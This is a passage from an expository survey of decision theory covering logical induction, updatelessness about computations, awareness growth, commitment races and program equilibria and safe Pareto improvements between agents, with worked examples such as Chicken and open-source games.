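Soto is more worried about other agents. If every agent followed the rule of using the results of its calculations, none could gain by committing before working out how others would respond. But an agent that breaks the rule might exploit those that follow it. Soto would follow the rule if sure that all the others did, but doubts that they would, because they may start with different priors and make commitments early. Committing in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent has to choose its commitment before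 it has thought much. Still, Soto expects almost all thinking to be safe in practice, which is a good reason for most agents to use most of their calculations.

### A market in mathematical statements

An agent that ignores some calculations needs probabilities for the statements it treats as uncertain. The usual argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell you a set of bets that is certain to lose. Demski and colleagues observe that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as you do. That assumption is hard to satisfy in mathematics, because a bookmaker who has thought for longer can take your money even if you both started with the same facts.

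*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, requires only that an agent's beliefs not be easy to exploit. A logical inductor is a program that simulates a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. The traders are simple programs that buy and sell by fixed rules. Every day, a separate program adds some newly proved theorems, and the inductor sets new prices. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the prices must prevent any polynomial-time trader that risks a limited amount from making unlimited profits. The restriction to polynomial time rules out calculations that quickly become unmanageable.

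Suppose shares in "this digit of pi is even" keep selling at 60 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share in each for an average profit of 10 cents, and its profits would grow without limit. The inductor can meet the condition only if such prices eventually settle near 50 cents. If a quick method of calculating distant digits exists, some trader will use it, and the prices will move towards $0 or $1. The market's prices therefore come to reflect patterns before anybody proves them. Logical inductors also come to treat their later prices as more reliable than their current ones.

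Logical inductors, which express confidence in mathematical sentences as market prices, are well suited to updating. *Math for AI safety* suggests pricing the sentence "my opponent will cooperate", so that an agent can adjust its confidence while it is still looking for a proof. But an updateless agent needs one set of prices to serve as its prior, and the early prices are very unreliable. The logical induction criterion only prevents traders from making unlimited profits, so the prices can be nonsense for any finite number of days. On the first day, a share in the false sentence "91 is prime" might sell for 95 cents. Demski and colleagues conclude that an agent that followed its first beliefs would be acting on essentially arbitrary judgements.

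An agent that waits for better probabilities also learns some of the facts it might want to ignore. Demski's 2017 design chooses a policy after a little thought and applies it after more, with the choice of policy gradually moving later. But Demski admits in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the design is unlikely to provide the insights one would want from a real solution. Demski and colleagues would prefer a prior that treats the results of calculations as UDT 1.1 treated Omega's sample flips. The agent used or ignored those flips depending on whether Omega's forecast took them into account.

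### A policy for every list of prices

To choose such a policy, the agent needs to know what counts as an observation. A coin flip has two results, but thinking changes an agent's beliefs in many small ways. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation, so a policy assigns an act to every possible list of prices. Even ten sentences priced to the nearest cent have about 10²⁰ possible lists.

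A logical inductor can't assess a policy like this because on any day it has priced only finitely many sentences. Suppose it has priced a thousand. A sentence giving tomorrow's prices for all thousand ("tomorrow's prices will be 0.50, 0.31, 0.88, ...") is much longer than any of them, so the inductor has no meaningful probability for the observations the policy is supposed to cover.

Soto and Demski worked on an updateless agent of this kind in the summer of 2023 and wrote a technical report called "Logically Updateless Decision-Making". Soto's CV lists Alex Appel as a third author and describes the project as developing new algorithms. According to Demski and colleagues, the report specified a version of UDT by adding conditions on rational belief to logical induction. They say this version was not very good and that the work did not produce the tiling theorem they wanted.

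Their 2025 paper sketches some repairs. The main one is *Bayesian logical induction*, an unpublished idea of Sam Eisenstat's. It divides sentences into "small" ones, which some trader buys or sells, and "large" ones, which none does. Since nobody trades the large sentences, the inductor can price them however it likes without giving any trader a profit. Eisenstat uses this freedom to give probabilities to future lists of prices. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's list will be *Q*, its probability for a sentence must equal the price in *Q*. Today's price must then be the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

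P(today) = Σ_Q P(tomorrow's list is *Q*) × price in *Q*.

Suppose a share in "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today and will cost either 80 or 30 cents tomorrow. The agent must give these a 40% and a 60% chance, because 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. If the price turns out to be 80 cents, the agent has made an ordinary observation that it had allowed for, and it can have a policy for that case. (Eisenstat rounds the prices so that the number of possible lists stays finite.)

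Demski and colleagues point out that the construction has a gap, because an agent that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's also satisfies the equation. Such an agent would assign zero probability to any change in price, so it would have no sensible way to plan for one. Its small beliefs probably wouldn't include this certainty, since prices do change and a logical inductor has to learn that they do. So the construction needs a further rule that makes the large beliefs agree with the small ones.

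An agent using UDT also needs to know what would follow if its policy prescribed a given act for a given list of prices, and sentences about this are long too. Soto proposed *universal instantiation*, which requires an agent to believe each instance of a general statement at least as strongly as the statement itself, however long the instance is. For example, an agent that is 99% confident that Omega rewards every policy of paying should be at least 99% confident that Omega rewards a policy of paying on a particular list of a thousand prices. Demski and colleagues also suggest that the expectation of *A* + *B* should equal the expectation of *A* plus that of *B*. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work with logical uncertainty, but they had not proved it by March 2025.

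### What would count as a solution

Under a successful theory, the agent would have to pay in a mugging that depends on a digit it couldn't calculate when it chose its policy, but calculate the same digit for an ordinary bet. The theory would let later calculations correct a bad early prior unless the agent had a specific reason to ignore them, so an early mistake about 91 wouldn't bind the agent just because it came first. The agent should also not want to rewrite itself, even though its earlier self can't predict what its later self will work out. The earlier self would also have to be able to run on a limited computer.

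An agent can be updateless about the wrong kind of uncertainty. The agent described in *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* was updateless about which set of axioms held, when it should have been updateless about the results of computations. Similarly, a chess player who is unsure which of two rulebooks is in force can plan for both, but that doesn't help a player who knows the rules and hasn't worked out whether White can force a win.

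Any solution also has to specify what happens in the impossible branch. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two problems, the lack of updatelessness about computations and the difficulty of reasoning sensibly about acts the agent doesn't take. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski asks whether solving the second would also solve the first. The proposal assumes a trusted set of axioms that can prove what an agent would have earned with a different strategy, but leaves open where the axioms would come from.

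*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, argues that there may be no fact of the matter for the axioms to capture. A logical inductor's traders calculate digits of pi in every way a reasonably fast program can, including methods nobody has invented yet and methods that check themselves for tampering. To change the digit, Omega would have to falsify all of these calculations, then everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics. If Omega alters only the calculations it can find, the result depends on how well the agent has hidden its calculations. Suppose the digit is odd, and two agents both intend to pay only if they calculate that it is odd. Omega misses most of the first agent's calculations, so that agent still finds an odd digit, agrees to pay and wins the prize. Omega alters the second agent's calculations, so that agent doesn't agree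 to pay and gets nothing. The two agents would have behaved identically in the real world, so this version of the problem is unfair in the sense that the tiling theorems exclude.

The essay still finds a useful rule for fairer cases. Suppose Omega pays $2 when a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 had it been 0. The agent may first look at another bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. Paying regardless earns 50 cents on average, and paying only when the visible bit is 1 earns 62.5 cents, as long as Omega leaves the visible bit unchanged when it imagines the hidden one coming out differently. The argument is Good's theorem with policies in place of acts. It suggests that an agent should use all the mathematics that the predictor holds fixed, and choose its policy only over what the predictor varies. (The proof assumes ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly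 cover a logical inductor.)

On this view, an agent that pays on a digit of pi is trying to influence a computation that the predictor actually runs, and needn't care about worlds where arithmetic is different. That makes paying easier to defend, but it also makes the right policy depend on how the predictor fills in the impossible branch. A theory of logical updatelessness would therefore have to specify which predictors it is meant for, since no agent can do well against all of them.

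## Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent can't plan for a possibility it has never conceived of. This differs from not having calculated a digit of pi, because the agent still knows that the digit is odd or even and can plan for both. Similarly, someone playing a new board game may not know whether her opponent holds a certain card, but she can plan for both cases. If she has never heard of a rule that lets him take cards from her hand, her plan won't account for it. When he uses the rule, she undergoes *awareness growth*, which means she comes to conceive of a possibility to which she had assigned no probability, not even zero.

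Ordinary updating doesn't cover such cases because it can't add a possibility. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that a Bayesian's universe only shrinks as information arrives, whereas people often experience theirs as expanding. An updateless agent has a further difficulty because it keeps following a plan it chose earlier. That plan gives no guidance if the new rule forbids a move it prescribes, and following it is foolish if the rule makes that move disastrous.

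### Closed and open minds

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish two ways to respond. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. If the plan prescribes an impossible act, the agent needs an extra rule, such as following the nearest plan it can. An *open-minded* updateless agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that looks best by the new prior among those that fit what it has already done.

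The open-minded agent still doesn't condition on its observations. Suppose it has been paying in the counterfactual mugging, and somebody tells it about No-mega, the imaginary predictor who rewards people for refusing. It asks how much weight it should have given No-mega from the start, and stops paying if the answer is high enough. But it still gives heads a probability of one half. (Demski uses "open-minded" more broadly in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, for updateless agents that learn over time.)

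### A game of Chicken

The main example in *Open-minded updatelessness* is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. They drive towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees his move before making hers. She gets 0 if she drives on and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he drives on, and −10 if they crash.

A normal predictor forecasts Alice's policy perfectly and chooses his best reply. If she would swerve when he drives on, he drives on. If she would drive on regardless, he swerves. A "crazy" predictor drives on whatever her policy is. He needn't be irrational, since he may simply prefer crashing to giving way. If Alice's prior probability for the crazy type is *p*, her two main policies are worth

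| If he drives on, Alice will | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

so she should swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

An updating Alice swerves whatever *p* is, because the predictor is already driving at her when she chooses, and swerving gets her −1 while crashing gets her −10. A normal predictor foresees this and always drives on. An updateless Alice who puts *p* at 5% drives on, so a normal predictor gives way to her. If she meets the crazy type, she crashes, even though only a crazy predictor would drive at someone with her policy.

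Suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She plans to drive on and expects the predictor to swerve. When he drives on instead, it first occurs to her that he might do so whatever her policy is. A closed-minded Alice still drives on, and they crash if he is crazy. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given the crazy type at the start. If she thinks each type should have had probability one half, driving on is worth −5 by her new prior, so she swerves.

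### Exploiting an open mind

The predictor may be normal after all. If he already knows about both types, he can work out that driving on will make Alice think of the crazy one and swerve. So he drives on, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if an adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent's new policy then does worse against that adversary than its old one would have done. They compare two criteria for open-minded agents:

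- *Ex ante optimal*: after any growth in awareness, the agent follows the best available policy by its revised prior.
- *Unexploitable*: the agent does the same unless this would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before.

No policy meets both criteria in Alice's game if *p* is above 1/10. Her only unexploitable policy is to drive on, which is worse than swerving under her new prior. At *p* = 1/2, driving on instead of swerving leaves her 1 better off against a normal predictor and 9 worse off against a crazy one.

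Macé and colleagues prefer ex ante optimality. If Alice endorses her new prior and rejects any policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept that others may sometimes exploit her. They think the alternative puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. One can add that if Alice had known about both types from the start, she would have swerved anyway and a normal predictor would have exploited that too, so discovering them late leaves her no worse off.

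A critic may worry that other people can influence which possibilities Alice considers. Someone could adopt an outlandish strategy in the hope that she will take it seriously and give in. On the open-minded view, this works only if she thinks the strategy deserved enough weight before anyone used it on her. If she settles on a 5% probability for the crazy type, she still drives on.

However, Alice first thinks of a crazy predictor at the moment she sees somebody driving at her. Hill (2012), in *Awareness and equilibrium*, distinguishes pure changes of awareness, in which a person only comes to consider a question, from compound ones, which also bring information. Alice's change is compound, and she is supposed to use the new idea while setting the information aside. If she gives the crazy type a high prior only because she has apparently just met one, she has updated after all and is much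 easier to exploit.

### Keeping the old ratios

Philosophers and economists who study awareness growth have looked for a rule that determines the new probabilities. They distinguish *refinement*, in which an old possibility splits into several, from *expansion*, in which a new possibility appears that is not part of any old one. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine somebody who thinks tonight's film will be either a thriller or a comedy. Realising that its language might be easy or difficult refines these possibilities. Realising that it might be a drama expands them, and Alice's discovery is also an expansion.

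The best-known rule is *reverse Bayesianism*, which says that the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Karni and Vierø derive it from an assumption about choice: discovering a new consequence shouldn't change a person's preference between two acts that differ only in the states she already thought possible. Suppose Alice had given 75% to a normal professional driver and 25% to a normal amateur. After conceiving of the crazy type, she might hold

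| | Normal professional | Normal amateur | Crazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possible prior | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Second possible prior | 72% | 24% | 4% |

and both priors satisfy the rule, because they keep the ratio at three to one. But she swerves under the first and drives on under the second. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of a new event. They reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't say what a person's first prior should be either. That is a fair defence of a theory of belief change, but Alice's decision depends on the number their theory leaves open.

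The rule also seems to give wrong answers about the old possibilities. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes a visitor to a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and thinks each man is 50% likely to be the singer. Bob is the only tenant she knows of, so she also thinks it 50% likely that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. If the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their old ratio of one to one, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

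One could restrict the rule to certain pairs of possibilities, but a second example makes it hard to say which. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. Reasonable changes in the two cases might be

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 1/3 |
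| Another tenant | – | 1/3 |
| | | |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails with a lion | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | – | 1/4 |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, so "a tenant" becomes more likely than "the landlord". In the coin example, heads and tails stay equally likely, so the lion becomes less likely than heads. The two cases have the same logical form, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can give the right answer in both.

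Mahtani's explanation is that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, a guest who has stayed many times in a small, homely flat would be astonished to meet another tenant, while a first-time guest in what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, suggests instead that a theory should first describe how the set of possibilities changes and only then how to extend the old beliefs to the new set.

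A new possibility can also be evidence about old ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning his birthday party, which hadn't occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely relative to their simply being warm friends, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has reasonably changed. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) proposes a more general rule, in which the agent also conditions on what it learns from the existence of the new concept. When this conditioning makes no difference, the rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism.

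### How little the usual arguments require

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, takes six arguments for ordinary updating and asks what each implies about awareness growth. They all support the same rule for new evidence, but here they lead to three different ones:

| Rule | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anything Goes | Nothing | It gives no guidance. |
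| Weak Reflection | The old probabilities must be an average of those the agent might come to hold. | Almost any change passes, if an opposite change elsewhere would balance it. |
| Conservatism | The old possibilities must keep their old probabilities. | It forbids reasonable changes. |

Pettigrew gives an example of a reasonable change that Conservatism forbids. You think Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal. With no other information, you might give each of the four positions a probability of a quarter, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from a third to a half. In cases of expansion like Alice's, the arguments for Conservatism support nothing stronger than Anything Goes.

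Alice has at least some reason to change her probabilities. If she stayed certain that the predictor was normal, she would pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if he is normal and nothing if he is crazy. She could lose money but couldn't gain any. Pettigrew uses an argument of this kind to show that a person who discovers a new possibility should change her old probabilities, though the argument doesn't determine what the new ones should be.

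The usual arguments fail partly because nobody can plan for a specific growth in awareness. To ask how you would respond to the idea of another tenant, you have to think of one, and your awareness has then already grown. This is a serious problem for UDT 1.1, which settles every response in advance. Alice's policy needs an entry for "he drives on, and I know that he may be crazy", but she can't write it before she has the idea. Pettigrew suggests treating such a plan as a disposition, which she can have without being aware of it.

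### Reconstructing a prior

Pettigrew thinks that old probabilities have authority only as long as a person continues to see the world through them. They tend to lose it when she realises that she would have started with different ones had she thought of the new possibility then. An open-minded agent applies much the same test. But Pettigrew's thinker may then update her new starting probabilities on all her evidence, while the open-minded updateless agent leaves the evidence out. Pettigrew also uses the test to describe what people tend to do, and denies that any rule settles when old probabilities should lose their authority. Macé and colleagues need more than a description, because they define the revised prior as the one the agent *should* have had.

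Macé and colleagues leave open how to set priors, but favour giving the agent general principles that it can apply to any set of possibilities. One candidate principle is to give every possibility the same probability. If Alice distinguishes two kinds of normal predictor and one crazy kind that prefers to crash, the crazy kind gets a probability of one third, and she swerves. If she distinguishes ten normal kinds, the crazy kind gets one eleventh, and she drives on. Her safety would then depend on how finely she classifies normal predictors. Macé and colleagues suggest a more realistic method, in which the agent considers what evolutionary processes might have shaped the predictor and how often they would produce a crazy one.

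The prior Alice reconstructs may also depend on the order in which she became aware of things. Hill warns that if becoming aware of something can by itself change a person's commitments, this order may affect which commitments she ends up with. There might then be no single set of beliefs that she would hold if she were fully aware. An open-minded agent only needs a prior for what it is aware of now, but two agents that had thought of the same possibilities in different orders could still disagree about what they should have believed.

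An agent might try to protect itself by including "something I haven't thought of" in its prior from the start. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this is well defined, because the agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to know what was left over. De Canson is more optimistic, and argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism can treat awareness growth as a growing ability to tell possibilities apart. Even if Alice can reserve some probability this way, she still has to decide how much of it to give the crazy predictor once she thinks of him.

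### When to close one's mind

An open-minded agent might want to bind itself to its present policy, whatever it thinks of later. According to Macé and colleagues, at least one of three things must be true for it to want this:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse.
- Others respond differently to a closed-minded agent, for example because its policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

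Suppose Alice can decide before the game whether to close her mind, and she knows that normal predictors will exploit an open one. Let *q* be her probability that the predictor is of some type she hasn't imagined, against which driving on would cause a crash. Closing her mind is then worth −10*q* and staying open is worth −1, so she should close it if *q* is below 1/10. The calculation is the same as for the crazy predictor, except that *q* is a guess about something she can't describe.

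Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents that make guesses of this kind, assigning a probability to discovering unknown consequences and a utility to consequences they can't yet imagine. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that their later work deals with new outcomes rather than new states of the world. Alice already knows what a crash is like, but she hasn't thought of a predictor who would cause one.

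If her guess is too low, she will close her mind when she should have kept it open, and she won't be able to correct the mistake when she later thinks of the crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues worry that commitment races could push early AI systems to commit while their priors still leave out important possibilities.

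## Several updateless agents together

In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before the other does, which means committing before it has thought much. Updateless agents have no reason to race against exact copies of themselves, because copies that run UDT 1.1 with the same prior all follow the same policy. Agents with different programs or priors may choose policies that conflict, because each chooses the policy that looks best by its own prior.

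### Chicken between two updateless agents

Suppose Alice and Bob are both updateless and drive towards each other, as Alice and the predictor did in the earlier game of Chicken. This time, neither can predict the other. Each can dare or yield, with these payoffs (Alice's first):

| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alice dares | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Bob were an exact copy of Alice and nothing distinguished their situations, they would make the same choice. Each would get 0 if both yielded and −10 if both dared, so both would yield. Tossing coins wouldn't help, because if each dared with probability *p*, the wins and losses from one daring while the other yielded would cancel out, and each would expect −10*p*².

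If Bob is a different agent, Alice needs a probability *y* that he will yield. Her options are then worth

dare: *y* × 1 + (1 − *y*) × (−10) = 11*y* − 10

yield: *y* × 0 + (1 − *y*) × (−1) = *y* − 1

and daring is better when 10*y* is greater than 9, or *y* is above 90%. If her prior puts *y* at 95%, daring is worth 0.45 and yielding −0.05, so she commits to daring. If Bob's prior gives the same 95% to her yielding, he commits too, and they crash. Each has followed the best policy by their own prior, and each loses 10.

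The game has three *Nash equilibria*, in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own strategy. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver dares 10% of the time. UDT selects the best policy for Alice given what she expects of Bob, but it doesn't make them expect the same equilibrium. A policy of yielding whenever Bob dares doesn't solve this either, because he could exploit it as the predictor did. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, concludes that two agents that refuse to let their choices depend on each other's demands face the ordinary game again, where each dares if it is confident enough that the other will yield.

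Alice's calculation leaves out the possibility that Bob thinks as she does. If he does, her daring is evidence that he will dare too. Let *c* be the chance that his choice matches hers for this reason, and suppose that otherwise he yields 95% of the time. Daring is then worth 0.45(1 − *c*) − 10*c* and yielding is worth −0.05(1 − *c*), so she should yield if *c* is above about 4.8%. Even a slight suspicion that they are alike would therefore prevent the crash. But DiGiovanni points out that two agents can accept the same decision theory and still reason differently, for example because they model the situation differently or notice different evidence.

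### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when agents can bind themselves at any time. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, provided that the other learns of it in time and swerves. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. Suppose Bob works out, just by thinking about Alice, that she won't swerve whatever he does. If he responds by swerving, she benefits because he thought about her, and if she can foresee this, she has a reason to commit. Bob can therefore lose an advantage by thinking about her before he has bound himself. Soto adds that even a little thought about the other player's incentives can have this effect. Each agent is tempted to commit before learning about the other, and both may do so at once.

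Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it can itself be a move in the race to commit first. Demski describes UDT as trying to move first in every game, or at least to have the option, since being able to decide early does no harm if the agent may also wait. This works well against an updating agent, which adapts to whatever policy it faces. But two updateless agents each want to settle their policy first, and also want to know how the other will react to it. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The race leaves each agent less time to choose a policy, even though a whole policy is harder to choose than a single act.

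Ignoring more evidence doesn't make the two agents' priors more similar. People often have similar expectations of one another because they have long experience of the same world, but Demski argues that agents who set aside what they have learned have no reason to arrive at the same prior.

Good intentions may not prevent a clash either. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible utility gain. Suppose they are dividing a resource, and the first AI's utility is proportional to its share while the second's is proportional to the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7% of the resource, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution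 gives the second 38.2%. If each insists on what it considers fair, their demands total 104.9%, and they go to war over the extra 4.9%.

### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent will get into commitment races. His example was the Ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 and get nothing if they can't agree. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by demanding more. If she honestly believes $6 is fair, they fail to agree only about one time in six. Yudkowsky doesn't have to commit before she does, and learning of her demand does him no harm.

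This works well against an opponent who considers how Yudkowsky will respond before choosing her demand, but DiGiovanni doubts that we can rely on opponents to do so. Yudkowsky doesn't let the other player's commitment determine how much he gives up, and she may be just as unwilling to adapt to his. If she expects most people to give in to fixed demands, she may make one and accept that it will occasionally fail. If opponents don't consider his response, the approach works only if nearly everyone adopts it and they roughly agree on what is fair.

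Yudkowsky accepts that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and says he was describing properties a solution should have. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer about one game into a general decision theory.

Soto doubts that greater intelligence will be enough for agents to coordinate. It helps a Go player beat humans but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Similarly, more capable agents may find better ways to coordinate and to exploit one another. In 2024, Soto gave a less than 50% chance that superintelligences would readily coordinate without falling into commitment races.

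There are also reasons to expect less conflict than the crash between Alice and Bob suggests. Soto compares an agent that stakes everything on its prior to a gambler who bets his whole fortune whenever the odds favour him, and who seldom stays rich for long. But an agent that always gives way may lose most of what it has to bullies. Kokotajlo later observed that committing to an aggressive demand is much less attractive if many others will resist it, as agents with a long history of dealing with bullies probably would. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

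The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. After a potentially fatal flaw turned up in that argument, the post was revised to claim only that, if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed scheme might keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.

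### Programs that read one another

Some remedies make one agent's commitment depend on the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate whatever happens gives the other player no reason to cooperate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that mutual cooperation can become stable if each agent commits to cooperating on condition that the other does too. Each must be able to check that the other's commitment is real.

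Computer programs could do this by reading each other. In an *open-source game*, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an act. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing only their own. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss two programs that achieve mutual cooperation in this way. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, so a single renamed variable is enough to make it defect. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is less fragile:

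```
def DupocBot(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent cooperates with DupocBot"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Here *k* is the length of the longest proof DupocBot will consider. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each needs a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove that *P* would be true if *P* had a proof, then it can prove *P*. Let *P* be "DupocBot cooperates with its twin". The code ensures that finding a proof of *P* would make the program cooperate, so the system can prove *P*, and both programs find the proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the simpler derivation for FairBot, a version with no limit on proof length, and assumes that the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves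 only true statements.

Duclaux and colleagues formalised this kind of reasoning in the proof-checking language Lean. They also experimented with programs that receive only partial information about each other, and found that more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

None of this requires updatelessness. A causal theorist can submit DupocBot too, because the other program reads it and so is causally affected by it. Reading code also doesn't settle which outcome to choose when the players want different ones. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two people, here called Alice and Bob, whose AI assistants have to arrange a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants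 choose different slots, both people get 0.

Suppose Alice assigns probability *f* to Bob having submitted a program that chooses the second slot unless her program is exactly "always choose the first", in which case it chooses the first. Otherwise, she thinks, his program always chooses the second. Insisting on the first slot is then worth 3*f* to her and accepting the second is worth 1, so she insists if *f* is above one third. If Bob reasons in the same way, each submits a program that always chooses its owner's favourite slot, and Alice and Bob never meet. This happens even though the programs could have read each other perfectly, because Alice and Bob each expected to gain from submitting one that ignored what it read.

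Agents could try to avoid this by making demands that they withdraw on finding an incompatible one, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), a research group that studies such conflicts, explains why they may refuse. Suppose two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may bind their successors before either finds out. If one promised to back down in such a case, the other could exploit the promise by demanding more, so each has a reason to make its demand unconditional. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make credible promises may also let an agent make credible threats.

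### Making failure less costly

Agents that disagree about what is fair can still agree to limit the damage if they fail to reach a deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for new instructions that players could give their representatives. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties play that leaves each at least as well off, however they would otherwise have played.

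*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) adapts the idea to players who act for themselves. In its example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened, and each can claim it with its navy or by announcement. The countries could instead play a "token game". They would first promise to carry out a particular lottery over real outcomes for each pair of moves. Each would then write its move on a piece of paper, and they would reveal the papers together.

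| Moves | Real dispute | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The extra value comes from outcomes in which one country controls the whole seaway, which is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. The countries wouldn't reach these outcomes by default, because a country that claims the other's waters does worse than if it had claimed only the disputed part. In the second row, a lottery gives control to the first country with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3, so the first averages 5 and the second 2.

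Every token payoff is 0.6 times the real one plus 2, so the countries have the same incentives in both games. In each, a country should choose its navy if it thinks the other is more than 77% likely to announce. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table has −5.5 in place of −4, but their formula gives −4, which the countries could achieve with an even lottery between both announcing and both sending navies.) The improvement is safe if the countries choose their token moves as they would have chosen their real ones and then keep their promises. Anyone can see whether they keep their promises, so a court or fear of a bad reputation could hold them to it.

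The method also needs some unused value to share out. The first game between Alice and Bob has none, because their payoffs add up to zero unless they crash. No token game with the same incentives could make the crash less bad without leaving somebody worse off in another outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when lotteries are available, a computer can efficiently decide whether a suitable token game exists. If the players can only promise not to use certain moves, the corresponding problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a third party chooses the game without assuming which equilibrium the players will reach.

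DiGiovanni and colleagues build the improvement into programs that read each other. Alice's and Bob's assistants could each have a clause saying that if their choices clash and both have the clause, they will take the third slot. Each person then gets 1 instead of 0. More generally, they prove that under certain assumptions, players never expect to do worse by using programs that guarantee each of them at least the worst payoff they could get from any efficient outcome. An outcome is *efficient* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In Chicken, this limits each driver's loss to 1, the amount a driver loses by yielding to one who dares. If both dared, the programs could replace the certain crash with a lottery in which both yield 90% of the time.

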